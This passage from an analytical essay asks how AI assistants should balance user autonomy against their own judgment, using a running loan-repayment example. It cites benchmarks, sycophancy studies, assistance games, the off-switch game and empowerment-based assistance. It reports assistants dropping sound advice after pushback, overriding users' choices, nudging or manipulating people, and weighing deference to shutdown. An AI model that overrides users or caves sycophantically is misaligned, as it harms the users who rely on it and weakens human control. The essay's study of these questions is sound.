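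Anthropic also tells Claude to consider users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic or dishonest, and not to assume too much about what they "really" want. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi quotes with approval a related rule that if Claude helps with a task, it must either do its best or make clear where it is falling short, though it need not explain why. Under this rule, Claude couldn't agree to Ana's plan and then quietly carry it out badly.

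In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that the assistant should not be a sycophant that says yes to everything, and that it "may politely push back" when a request goes against the user's best interests. OpenAI described another part as explaining how the model balances users' autonomy with precautions against harm. The wording may have changed, because the Model Spec has evolved substantially since 2024, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*.

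The main difference is how much each company spells out. OpenAI's sentence about pushing back permits the assistant to object but leaves open what it should do if the user insists. Anthropic expects Claude to mention problems that affect the user's final goal, and tells it to proceed the user's way after raising a concern.

The companies also take different approaches to users at risk of serious harm. Under the Model Spec's rule on imminent harm, quoted in *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the assistant should "proactively try to prevent imminent real-world harm" without overstepping, judging or prescribing a solution. It should disclaim expertise, suggest safety precautions and keep to generic advice. If Ana planned to ration her insulin to repay her loans faster, an assistant following this rule would warn her of the danger without being asked, but would not tell her what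 to do about it.

Anthropic generally prefers judgment to set responses like these. Its example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when people discuss emotional topics, even when this isn't in the person's interest. Anthropic worries that a model trained on such a rule might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to.

A fixed response can also defeat its own purpose. Ahmed and colleagues used language models to judge whether assistants followed the imminent harm rule. Because the rule calls for generic advice, the models failed assistants for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR could have saved a life.

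Written rules don't guarantee behaviour either. Ahmed and colleagues tested 16 models from six developers, and for three of those developers they compared a model's responses with the company's published rules, using the same model as judge. Average adherence was about 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The models are now old, and Anthropic's rules dated from 2023. Ahmed and colleagues also cite an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made it more sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's specification.

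### Measuring support for agency

In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they think support users' agency. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users, which the researchers' pipeline filtered down to 500. Another model, o3, graded each assistant's replies, starting from 10 points and deducting points for faults on a list. In the learning test, for example, an assistant lost 7 points for giving away the answer and 4 for not asking guiding questions.

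| Behaviour | What the imaginary user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks a question but leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Holds an unusual value that conflicts with an ordinary benefit such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Writes a paragraph containing one false claim, with no request | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and argues that it should | 39.2% |
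| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance towards an answer without being told it | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Two of these tests closely match Ana's case. She needs an assistant that corrects misinformation if she has the interest rates the wrong way round, and one that doesn't steer her back towards putting money first if she knows the rates and wants to repay her brother first. xAI's models scored 50.6% for correcting misinformation, the highest of any developer, and 52.0% for avoiding value manipulation. Meta's models did best on value manipulation, at 56.2%, and Anthropic's came last, at 25.1%, although they supported agency most overall. Models from developers other than xAI typically neither corrected the false claim nor repeated it, so they might not have told Ana about her mistake.

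On deferring decisions, Anthropic scored 59.5%, Google 42.5%, Meta 30.3%, OpenAI 26.1% and xAI 17.8%. Assistants typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action. That is a questionable reason to mark them down. An adviser can recommend something and still leave the decision to the user, so a low score may reflect plain speaking as much as a lack of respect.

Newer models were not consistently better. Four of the latest models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81% for asking clarifying questions, while 12 older ones scored below 10%. But Claude's score for maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90% in several Claude 3.5 versions to 12.7% in Claude 4 Sonnet.

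Sturgeon and colleagues warn against using the benchmark as a leaderboard or training target. People disagree about what agency is, and some may reasonably prefer an assistant that guesses what they mean to one that asks. The tests cover only single replies, in English, to messages that a model wrote. The unusual values were deliberately odd, such as a fondness for palindromes, so the results may not carry over to ordinary values such as loyalty to a brother.

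The researchers also asked 468 people to rate 900 of the replies. The raters agreed with one another only weakly, at 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement, while o3 agreed with their average at 0.58. This suggests that o3 was a reasonable stand-in for human raters, but it doesn't show that either measured agency correctly. The benchmark also didn't test whether people who used a high-scoring assistant ended up with more control over their lives.

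### When the user prefers the worse option

An assistant might state the problem clearly in its first reply and then drop it once the user objects. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues tested this in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, an October 2026 preprint, using 450 medical cases involving children, older adults and animals. A language model played a caregiver who asked another model for advice over up to five exchanges. In some conversations the caregiver stated no preference, and in others they wanted a treatment that was worse according to clinical guidance.

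Five of the six main models gave appropriate advice in 88% to 96% of cases when the caregiver first asked without stating a preference. The sixth, the small Qwen 3 8B, did so in 74%. The researchers then took the cases that each model had answered well and counted how often its advice became inappropriate by the fifth exchange. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this happened in 3.9% of cases when the caregiver stated no preference and 33.9% when the caregiver wanted the worse treatment. The corresponding figures were 19.3% and 70.2% for Claude Sonnet 5, and 27.5% and 37.5% for Kimi K2.5.

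Most models mostly avoided giving inappropriate advice in their first reply, but every model worsened the most after a single follow-up message. Claude Sonnet 5 had given inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases after its first reply and in 42.0% after its second.

Unlike a caregiver, Ana is choosing for herself. Mishra and colleagues compared requests from patients and caregivers in 112 cases where an older patient could plausibly have asked for advice directly. Inappropriate advice rose by 35.4 percentage points when the patient expressed a preference for the worse treatment and by 33.4 points when the patient's adult child did, a difference too small to be meaningful.

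Under the second position, a competent patient who has heard the objections may choose the worse treatment, and an assistant that then helps has arguably done nothing wrong. A parent can't waive an infant's interests in the same way. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 maintained its clinical objections but still offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up. Stating those objections would have done more to justify its help if the patient had been the adult in the conversation. Because the study scores the care that the assistant ends up supporting, it can't distinguish assistants that gave up their assessment from those that kept it and deferred to the user.

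The size of the effect is also uncertain. Two medical trainees reviewed 60 of the conversations. In a matched subset, they found that the caregiver's preference increased inappropriate advice by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points, while the automated judge found an increase of 46.7 points. All the caregivers were simulated and never changed their preference, but real caregivers might.

Training a model on written principles seems to help only a little with this problem. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a Qwen model generate its own training exercises from rules they had adapted partly from Claude's constitution. In a separate test, the share of questions it ended up answering correctly after a user challenged it rose from 84.2% to 86.3%. The same training had a much larger effect on its rate of unethical actions in simulated workplace emergencies, which fell from 79.1% to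 3.8%.

### Advice from a persuasive system

Mill allows us to persuade people, but this looks less safe if the persuader is much better at it than any person. Sturgeon and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models can substantially reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, even though such beliefs were thought to be largely resistant to change. If an assistant can shift beliefs like those, it could probably talk Ana into paying the large loan first. Her final "yes" would then be weaker evidence that she had decided for herself.

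If Ana has the rates the wrong way round, saying nothing leaves her to act on a mistake. Stating bare facts isn't entirely neutral either, since Sunstein counts warnings, reminders and even the disclosure of a card's interest rate as nudges. Because advice can't be free of influence, the second position can instead require the assistant to influence Ana only through reasons she can assess.

Cholbi draws on the philosopher George Tsai to explain how giving reasons can fall short of respect. Someone can give another person many relevant reasons while subtly pressing for a quick decision. Every reason may be sound, but the person has no chance to weigh them together. For Tsai, respect depends partly on the timing and tone of the advice and on whether the other person can consider it on their own terms.

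The developer's choice of what to reward probably matters more than the assistant's tone. If the developer rewards the assistant whenever Ana switches loans, the assistant will tend to learn whatever wording gets her to switch, whether or not it informs her. A better measure would be whether she can afterwards say what each order costs and when her brother would get his money. The assistant could score well on this even if she kept her plan. The assistant should also mention her plan's advantages, including that it leaves her with only one loan by month 5.

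This answer is only partial, because people can't easily tell whether they agreed with an argument because it was good or because it was well put, and an assistant may not be able to tell either. For a decision about 400 euros, it seems enough to give the figures briefly and stop. The more a choice depends on Ana's values, the stronger the case for giving facts without arguing.

### How often to repeat a warning

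The arguments of Mill, Feinberg and Cholbi don't set a fixed number of warnings, but Tsai's point about pressure suggests a test. A second warning is justified if it gives Ana something she didn't have after the first. If she never replied, she may not have seen the message, and a reminder gives her another chance to consider it. If she replied that she knew about the 400 euros and wanted to pay her brother anyway, repeating the figure gives her no new reason, though it could still change her mind by wearing her down.

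A reminder also quickly becomes less useful, because most of the extra cost comes from Ana's first few payments. If she switched after making two payments to the small loan, she would still save about 210 euros, but after four she would save only about 5. One reminder before the second payment seems reasonable if she hasn't answered, but a warning in month 5 would be pointless.

New facts can reopen the question. If the bank raised the rate on the large loan to 3%, Ana would have agreed to a lower cost than the one she now faced, and the assistant should tell her. It should also speak up if she later showed that she had misunderstood the rates. A real deadline, such as the date her next payment leaves her account, is worth mentioning, but a countdown designed to hurry her is the kind of pressure Tsai describes.

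The assistant can stop raising the subject without changing its assessment. If Ana asks in month 3 which loan costs more, it should give the same answer as before, even though she has already rejected the advice. That would avoid both nagging her and the problem Mishra and colleagues observed, in which sound advice was abandoned after a single follow-up message.

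## Third position: work towards the goal the user is taken to have

Suppose Ana swipes away the assistant's one warning without reading it, and the assistant then pays the small loan every month as she asked. If she mixed up the interest rates, she loses 400 euros and gets nothing she wanted. According to the third position, the assistant has failed her, because people ask for help to reach their goals, and an instruction is only their best guess at how to get there. A helper who follows the wording of an instruction when doing so plainly defeats its purpose harms the person.

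Software has worked this way on a small scale for decades. "Do What I Mean" packages from around 1970 corrected programmers' errors by interpreting what they had intended to write, and few programmers would call that an intrusion. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) mentions those packages and adds the example of a self-driving car. The car should give way to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but it shouldn't let a child switch on manual mode by accident. The third position extends this treatment from accidental errors to whole plans. As long as the assistant is right about the goal, it corrects only the means, so the position's defenders can call this weak paternalism at most.

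### How an assistance game works

The formal model behind this position is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot (meaning any autonomous system) receive the same reward, which depends on what the human values. The human knows what she values, but the robot has to work it out from her behaviour.

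Milli and colleagues study a simple version in which the human gives orders. Each round has four steps:

1. The human looks at the situation and orders the robot to take some action.
2. The robot treats the order as evidence about her values and updates its estimate of them.
3. The robot takes whichever action scores best on that estimate, whether or not she ordered it.
4. The action benefits or harms her according to her true values, which the robot still can't see.

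Each action has a list of features, and the human's values are the weights she puts on them. For Ana, the features might be the interest she pays and the number of months her brother waits. An action's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight.

To let the robot relate her orders to her values, Milli and colleagues assume that she is noisily rational. The probability that she gives an order is proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is what the ordered action is worth to her and β measures how erratic she is. She nearly always orders the best action when β is close to 0, and orders almost at random when it is very large.

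Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant starts out thinking Ana is equally likely to want to pay as little as possible or to repay her brother first. Paying the small loan first is worth 400 euros less to her than the other order if she has the first goal, and 600 euros more if she has the second. With β at 200 euros, she would ask to pay the small loan first about 12% of the time if she wanted to save money, and about 95% of the time if she wanted to repay her brother. So when she asks for this, the probability that she wants to save money falls from 50% to about 11%. With β at 1,000 euros, it falls only to about 38%, because the assistant takes her to be more erratic and so learns less from what she tells it to do.

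### When inference beats obedience

Milli and colleagues compare this robot with one that simply follows every order. They prove that if the robot's model of the human is correct, the best inferring robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and that it does better unless the human is perfectly rational. It never does worse on average because it can always follow the order, and it departs from the order only when all the evidence favors another option. It does better by combining evidence from many orders. If someone pays her most expensive loan first nine times and a cheaper one the tenth time, the tenth choice is probably a mistake, and a robot that remembers the earlier choices can correct it.

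A robot can do better than the person giving it orders only if it sometimes disobeys. As it learns about the person, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for them. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot's eventual gain was larger when the human was more irrational, though it learned more slowly because that human's orders were poorer evidence of what they wanted.

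The guarantee depends on the model, and Milli and colleagues expect any robot's model of human preferences to be wrong somewhere. Leaving out something the person cares about is especially damaging, because the robot then obeys less than it should and may do worse than if it had followed orders blindly. Including things she doesn't care about is much safer, since the robot becomes more obedient and still ends up with the full advantage over blind obedience.

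Ana's brother could easily be a feature missing from the assistant's model. If the model contains only the total she pays and the month in which she is free of debt, paying the small loan first is worse on both counts. No set of weights then makes it the best plan, unless the assistant supposes that Ana likes paying interest or being in debt. Milli and colleagues show that a robot that infers a person's values never follows an order unless it would be best under some values the robot considers possible. This assistant would therefore go on treating Ana's order as a mistake, however often she repeated it.

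As a safeguard, they suggest that the robot obey for an initial period (ten orders in their experiment) and check how often it can find values that would make an order, taken alone, the best choice. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this helped when features were missing and did no harm when none were. The check relies on the robot estimating her values by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make her orders most probable. Unlike the theoretically optimal robot, a robot that does this also acts the same however erratic it assumes she is, so approximate methods can be safer than the optimal one.

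Another difficulty is that a noisily rational person errs at random, whereas Ana, if she has the rates the wrong way round, makes the same error every month. An assistant that allowed for the possibility that she wanted to repay her brother would read each payment as further evidence that she did. It could correct a wrong payee, but it would become steadily more confident that her false belief about the rates was a preference. Milli and colleagues accept that people are not truly noisily rational. They want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to follow orders, and in the meantime to err on the side of obedience.

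### Why an uncertain assistant waits

The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, shows why a robot of this kind might let a person stop it. The robot has a possible action but is uncertain whether it would be good or bad for the human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait while the human decides whether to switch it off.

Let U be what the action is worth to the human. Acting at once is worth the average of U across everything the robot considers possible, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the human is perfectly rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. It is never worth less than acting or switching off, and it is worth more than both whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

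Suppose moving Ana's money to the large loan is worth 400 euros to her if her plan is a mistake and minus 600 if it isn't. Let p be the chance that it is a mistake. Acting at once is worth 400p − 600(1 − p) on average. If a perfectly rational Ana gets to decide, she stops every transfer that would hurt her, so waiting for her decision is worth 400p on average. The difference is 600(1 − p), which is 240 euros when p is 0.6, 60 euros when it is 0.9 and 6 euros when it is 0.99.

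So the more confident the assistant is, the less reason it has to defer, whether or not its confidence is justified. An assistant that has never considered the brother may be almost certain that Ana is mistaken, and will then see almost nothing to gain by asking her. Waiting for Ana would also be worth less if she often stopped transfers that would have helped her. Milli and colleagues write that obedience depends on a trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality.

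In this model, the user's decision counts only as information. In the off-switch game, a robot that could predict the person's answer would gain nothing by waiting for it. Groll's doctor, by contrast, needs Bob's permission to operate even if she can predict his answer perfectly.

### Silence, an offer or a transfer

Asking users questions takes up their time, and they don't always answer. In 1999 the computer scientist Eric Horvitz proposed that software account for this by using two thresholds for the probability that the user has a particular goal. Below the lower threshold the software should do nothing, between the two it should ask, and above the higher one it should act. Applying this to Ana's case takes only a few more numbers.

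Silence is worth 0, since it leaves her plan as it is. The transfer is worth 400 euros if she is mistaken and minus 600 if she isn't. The 600 covers any harm to her from keeping her brother waiting. An offer takes 10 euros' worth of her attention. If she is mistaken, she accepts it 80% of the time and otherwise misses or ignores it. If she isn't mistaken, she declines.

The offer is then worth 0.8 × 400p − 10, or 320p − 10, and the transfer is worth 1,000p − 600. The offer is better than silence when p is above 10/320, or about 0.03, and better than the transfer when p is below 590/680, or about 0.87.

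| Chance that Ana is mistaken | Silence | Offer | Transfer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | −4 | −580 | Silence |
| 0.3 | 0 | 86 | −300 | Offer |
| 0.6 | 0 | 182 | 0 | Offer |
| 0.9 | 0 | 278 | 300 | Transfer |

If the assistant could only act or stay silent, it would act whenever p was above 0.6. If it can also ask, that threshold rises to 0.87, and it can help even when it only slightly suspects that something is wrong. Offering to act therefore satisfies most of the reasons for taking the third position.

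The thresholds depend on the assumptions. If the interruption costs 50 euros, perhaps because Ana is at work and has already had four messages that morning, the offer is better than silence only above about 0.16, and the upper threshold falls to about 0.81. An assistant that values her attention more will therefore leave her alone more often when it is unsure, but also act without asking more often when it is fairly sure.

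The acceptance rate has a more worrying effect, because the more Ana ignores her assistant, the stronger its case for acting without her. If she accepted only half of the offers when mistaken, the assistant would have reason to act without her at about 0.74. Someone who had muted the assistant because its messages annoyed her would probably be appalled by this. When a user doesn't reply, sending a second message is usually better than making a transfer. If the second message reached 80% of the mistaken users who missed the first, and everyone else had replied the first time, the upper threshold would rise to about 0.95.

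The calculations also assume that Ana never accepts an offer that is bad for her. If the assistant persuaded one in ten users who had good reasons for their plans to accept, making the offer would be better than staying silent only when the assistant's confidence was above about 0.18. A more persuasive assistant therefore has to be more confident before it speaks.

### Advice the user can turn down

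The 80% is an assumption about Ana, and researchers have studied assistants that must learn such things while they help. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) presents an early model, in which the assistant can see everything except the user's goal and at each turn may help or do nothing. In one application, it guessed which folder a person was looking for and offered shortcuts. In two game-like tasks, it substantially reduced the work people had to do. For some of their theoretical results, Fern and colleagues assumed that users always recognise a helpful action and that an unhelpful one never hurts them. The second assumption suits an unwanted folder shortcut, which is easy to ignore, better than an unwanted loan payment.

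*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2023) tests an assistant that advises a user it has never met. The assistant suggests an action, watches what the user does, and uses the response to estimate the user's goal and any bias that might lead them to reject good advice. The paper models a user who first picks the best action they can think of and then compares it with the suggestion. The better the suggestion looks to them, the more likely they are to switch.

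One task was to manage stocks of three products when demand was uncertain. Simulated users scored 123.7 on average without help and 185.5 with advice. The best method that learned a user's goal and then took over scored 165.6. Advice did almost as well as an assistant that already knew the goal when it took over, which scored 187.6. In the other task, users planned a day trip from 100 possible stops, and about half the users refused to consider any stop more than 500 metres from their current route. Advice overtook the automated methods after 18 interactions. An assistant that could also change the plan itself overtook them after 8, partly because it could bypass this refusal. However, users could no longer stop it from making a bad change.

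De Peuter and Kaski think advice did well largely because users could ignore it when it was bad. But all the users were simulated, and the researchers had built them to reject most bad advice. They warn that some biases may lead people to accept bad advice, and that an assistant with an accurate model of someone's biases could exploit them to weaken that person's control.

Good advice can also fail because the user follows only part of it. Dieckow and Murena (2026) give a small example in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. A user can go left for a safe reward of 0.5, or go right and face another choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. Without help, an inexperienced user takes the safe 0.5. The best plan is to go right twice, so the assistant suggests that. Suppose the user accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does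 what they would have done anyway, which at the second choice means picking at random. They then earn (1 − α)/2 + α² on average, which is more than 0.5 only if α is above one half. A user who accepts a quarter of the suggestions earns about 0.44, less than the 0.5 they would have earned without an assistant.

Suppose the assistant advises Ana to move the large loan to a lender that charges no interest for six months and 3% a month after that, then move it again before the six months are up. This may be the cheapest plan, but if she forgets the second move, she pays more than if she had left the loan where it was. Someone who knew how often she forgot things would suggest a simpler plan.

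Dieckow and Murena's assistant plans around the user's likely behaviour in this way. They prove that its help can't leave the user worse off on average if its model of the user is right. In their simulations, the most harmful errors came from greatly overestimating how often the user would accept its suggestions. When they made users less receptive over time and let the assistant stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the moments that mattered most. They tested it only in a toy grid world with no human users, so the results don't show how people would respond, but they do suggest that the 80% matters as much to Ana as the interest rates do.

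### Whose standards count?

The arithmetic doesn't settle whether an assistant that is confident enough to act may do so. London and Heidari (2023) offer one defence in *Beneficent Intelligence*. They tie help to a person's life plan, meaning the considered goals and values that make up a good life for that person, which they distinguish from passing preferences. A speaker that plays music on command may satisfy a preference, but it does little for most people's life plans, and London and Heidari don't count it as meaningful help.

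They illustrate justified paternalism with two friends talking on a subway platform. One wants the uptown train but is so caught up in the conversation that he boards the downtown one, and the other pulls him off. London and Heidari consider this justified under four conditions:

- the helper knows what the person would choose if well informed, given their own values;
- the person is ignorant of some fact that would change their choice;
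- there is no way to tell them in time;
- the burden of the interference doesn't outweigh the risk of leaving them alone.

Stopping the whole train would fail the last condition. Moving Ana's money fails the third, because the assistant can send her a message. It probably also fails the first, because a 90% chance of being right about her values is not the same as knowing them.

Suppose instead that Ana tells the assistant that this month's 250 euros must go to the large loan, then picks the wrong payee as she boards a long flight. The payment will go out in an hour. This case would meet all four conditions: the assistant knows what she wants, she doesn't know about her mistake, the assistant can't reach her, and holding the payment until she lands would do her almost no harm.

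London and Heidari also explain formally what an unjustified transfer takes from Ana. They score each option separately on each thing the person values. An option belongs to the person's best set if no other option is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Paying the large loan first is cheaper, and paying the small loan first repays her brother sooner, so if Ana cares about both money and her brother, both orders are in her best set. An interaction is permissible only if, for every option in that set, she still has one at least as good in every respect. Rerouting her money removes the order that repays her brother early and puts nothing as good in its place. The 400 euros can't make up for this in London and Heidari's account, because they don't put all of a person's values on one scale.

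They don't want developers to build paternalistic assistants, because they expect mistakes about people's values to be common. They are more accepting of restrictions that people set up for themselves, such as software that stops someone sending messages while drunk or blocks calls from scammers.

Ben-Moshe goes further, since he would sometimes allow interference with a person's ends. He describes Mr. R., who is paralysed in a riding accident and asks his doctors to disconnect his ventilator. Two years earlier, Mr. R. had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death. An intern who wants to refuse can appeal to values that Mr. R. has long lived by. Ben-Moshe thinks refusing on this basis is easier to justify than giving blood to a Jehovah's Witness on the grounds that society considers the patient's religion mistaken.

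Ben-Moshe adds a condition that limits what an assistant could do. This kind of interference is easiest to justify if the person could come to accept the standard by thinking it through. The helper should therefore avoid anything that undermines the person's ability to deliberate, and must eventually accept a refusal. If Mr. R. still wants to die after discussing it over a long period, his doctors should concede that he may really want this. Ben-Moshe would also require the doctors to know the patient well, or to rely on someone who does, and to talk with him at length before or after they interfere.

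Suppose Ana told the assistant in January that she wanted to clear her debts as cheaply as possible, whatever her family thought. In March, after a difficult call with her brother, she tells it to pay the small loan first. By Ben-Moshe's reasoning, the assistant might hold the payment for a day and ask whether what she said in January still applies. It could not secretly pay the large loan, because that would give her nothing to think through. Even the delay is risky, because people do change their minds, and Yang's experiments suggest that an assistant can easily mistake a new decision for a lapse.

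### Choice engines and nudging at scale

Sunstein defends a gentler way of steering people towards their goals. He argues that choices have to be arranged somehow, since a pension form must make either joining or staying out the default, and that the arrangement might as well be a good one, provided that its aims are legitimate and its designers are open about it and avoid manipulation. But a default that helps most people may harm others. Research on sugary drinks found that warning labels had little effect on people with poor self-control, whom they were meant to help, and more effect on people who didn't need them and disliked them. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) reports that Sunstein, in a 2024 article on "choice engines", suggests AI could deal with this by personalising the nudge. The assistant would preselect the large loan for a user who wanted to save money,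 and leave Ana's payee alone if she was repaying her brother.

Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, disputes the premise. He argues that people always make choices in some setting, but it doesn't follow that someone must design the setting to steer them. All cities have layouts, yet many old ones grew without a planner. A payment screen has to show some payee, but showing the one Ana used last month is different from showing the one the assistant wants her to use.

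His main worry is scale. When a health agency puts a warning on every bottle, everyone sees the same label and can object to it. If an assistant nudges each user differently, people have no common experience to discuss, and a general notice that their assistant may be nudging them would be of little use, like a cookie banner. Personalised nudges therefore make it harder to achieve the openness that Sunstein himself demands.

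Koralus also expects people to learn less. Every nudge relies on somebody's model of how the world works, and people who mostly see choices filtered by that model have fewer chances to find out where it is wrong. People partly discover what they value by making decisions, so an assistant that filters enough of their choices could change the standards by which they judge it. Once lenders know which criteria assistants use, they have an incentive to design loans that score well on those criteria.

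He also asks who the assistant acts for. Few people would choose to buy an assistant that showed them warnings they hated, so he thinks many personalised nudges make sense only if someone other than the user largely controls the assistant.

A defender of the third position can accept much of this. Koralus's strongest points concern systems that work from centrally set criteria. If Ana writes down her own goal and can see and correct what the assistant has inferred from it, the assistant is steering her towards a goal she chose. Koralus also allows that defaults don't always undermine autonomy, because nobody can consider every choice modern life presents. The assistant could also keep a record of each default it changed and why, so that outsiders could look for patterns across users. This would restore some accountability, although a user who never opened the record would still be steered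 without noticing.

But personal control doesn't remove the problem of scale. A friend who misjudges Ana affects only her, while an assistant can repeat the misjudgment across millions of accounts. Suppose it overrides a million users in her position, each with a 0.9 chance of being mistaken. If those estimates are accurate, the transfers gain 22 euros more per user than offers would. They also go against the considered wishes of 100,000 people, each of whom loses 600 euros.

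### Can an override have a price?

In these sums, moving Ana's money without asking costs 600 euros if she turns out not to be mistaken, and is pure gain if she is. A defender of the consent rule will object that this leaves out what is wrong with acting without her consent. Groll's Sabina is at fault even in the version where her friend would have loved her to pay his debts.

Raising the price doesn't answer the objection. At 6,000 euros instead of 600, the assistant should act once p is above about 0.985, and at 60,000 once it is above about 0.9985. A sufficiently confident assistant will act however high the price is, and the least trustworthy assistants may be the most confident.

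A better reply is to subtract a penalty for every override, including those that turn out well. Even if Ana is certainly mistaken, the transfer is worth 400 euros and the offer 310, so any penalty over 90 euros makes the offer better at every value of p. In a case like hers, then, even a modest regard for her right to decide rules out the override.

If switching saved 40,000 euros and everything else stayed the same, the charge would no longer protect Ana, because overriding her when she is mistaken would be worth about 8,000 euros more than making her an offer. The defender can raise the charge again, but her will is then just one more consideration to weigh, as it was for the assistant that gave a 500-euro bonus to any plan she had chosen herself. Someone who thinks her refusal settles the matter will reject any figure. The defender can answer that a rule with no exceptions would forbid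 Mill's passer-by from seizing the man at the bridge if the man had once said that he never wanted anyone's help. Both answers have some force, and we can't decide between them by adjusting the numbers.

Ana can avoid much of the dispute by deciding in advance. She might tell the assistant to hold any payment that looks like a slip, to send her one message about anything that would cost her more than 100 euros, and never to choose a payee for her. The assistant would still need to estimate how likely a payment was to be a slip, but when it held one it would be following her instructions. She would have to set these rules before she knew which mistakes she would make, and she could change them whenever they got in her way.

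## Fourth position: leave the goal alone and widen what the user can do

Under the third position, an assistant can work against Ana if it guesses her goal wrongly, for example by misjudging how much she cares about her brother. The fourth position is meant to avoid that guess. The assistant should increase Ana's control over what happens, whatever her goal is, and let her use that control as she likes.

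In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) imagine a person who wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person or move the objects. Either would get the person through, but moving the objects would also let them stop halfway or turn back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which found potential for disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, calls for assistants that support people's power to act.

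### Control measured in bits

In machine learning, empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions can determine what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as the largest possible mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow:

E = max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which state will follow, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the person did. The maximum is taken over every way the person could distribute their choices among the available actions, so empowerment depends on what they could do, regardless of what they usually do. If each action has only one possible result, H(S | A) is zero and empowerment is log₂ n, where n is the number of distinct results the person can bring about.

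Suppose Ana puts the whole 250 euros into one of her two loans each month. Over two months she can make four different sequences of payments, each leaving a different pair of balances, so she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Over three months she has eight distinct outcomes, or 3 bits. If the assistant sends every payment to the large loan whatever she chooses, only one outcome is possible and she has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An override like this gets the lowest possible score even though it saves her money.

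Extra options empower a person only if they lead somewhere new. In another example from Du and colleagues, a robot controls four doors, but one is too small for the person and two others lead to the same place. Opening all four gives the person no more empowerment than opening the right two.

Information can add to a person's control. *Active Inference* (2026) describes an agent with 0 bits of control because it predicts the same observation for every action. After it checks a cue, it predicts a different result for each of its three actions. By the same reasoning, Ana gains some control when she learns the two interest rates, because she can then predict what each payment will do.

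### Tests in grids, games and kitchens

Du and colleagues compared two assistants in a simulated grid where heavy blocks trapped a person trying to reach a goal that the assistants couldn't see. One assistant inferred the goal and moved blocks according to its best guess. The other, an empowering assistant, moved blocks to increase the number of distinct states the person could reach.

When blocks surrounded the person at the centre of the grid, goal inference always worked if the assistant had two candidate goals and one was right. The person reached the goal in 55% of trials if neither candidate was right, and in 50% if every square was a candidate. With the empowering assistant, the person always reached the goal but took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when goal inference worked best. Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited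 beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue.

Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a game where the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site. A software copilot could change the player's controls but didn't know where the site was. One version learned only from the game's rewards. The other also got a small bonus for states from which random moves led to widely scattered positions. This bonus was a rough substitute for empowerment, which takes too long to compute during a game. The second copilot learned to steady the craft, and players landed successfully 33% of the time with it, compared with 17% with the first. But when the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover.

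Myers, Ellis and colleagues made the idea practical in larger environments in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024). They replaced the maximum with effective empowerment, which measures how much a person's actions influence the future given how the person actually behaves. Their assistant learned to predict future states with and without knowing the person's current action, and received a reward based on the difference between the two predictions.

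In grids with five or more blocks, the newer method beat the 2020 method, which did worse than random moves. The newer method also helped a simulated cook in the game Overcooked. In a cramped kitchen, the cook and assistant together scored 91.3, compared with 69.3 when the assistant moved at random and 39.2 when it inferred the cook's reward. In another kitchen, the assistant waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. It had learned to follow the cook's lead. No real people took part in these tests.

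Myers and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions and over a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the person's average reward. Raising empowerment therefore raises a lower bound on that average. But the average covers all the goals the person might have, each equally likely, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that Ana will do better at the particular goals she has.

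### An assistant that stops at the decision

Programmers often accept a long block of code from an AI assistant and then have to fix the part where it guessed wrong. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, trained an assistant to stop before that part.

Their argument rests on an upper bound. A person's next action can't carry more information about the future than there was uncertainty about the action itself. If a language model can predict the next line, writing it gives the programmer almost no influence over the program, so the assistant may as well write it. Design decisions are harder to predict, so the assistant leaves them to the programmer. The training has four steps:

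1. Take a program and cut it at a random point.
2. Have a language model estimate the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The model sees the code so far but not the problem the code is meant to solve.
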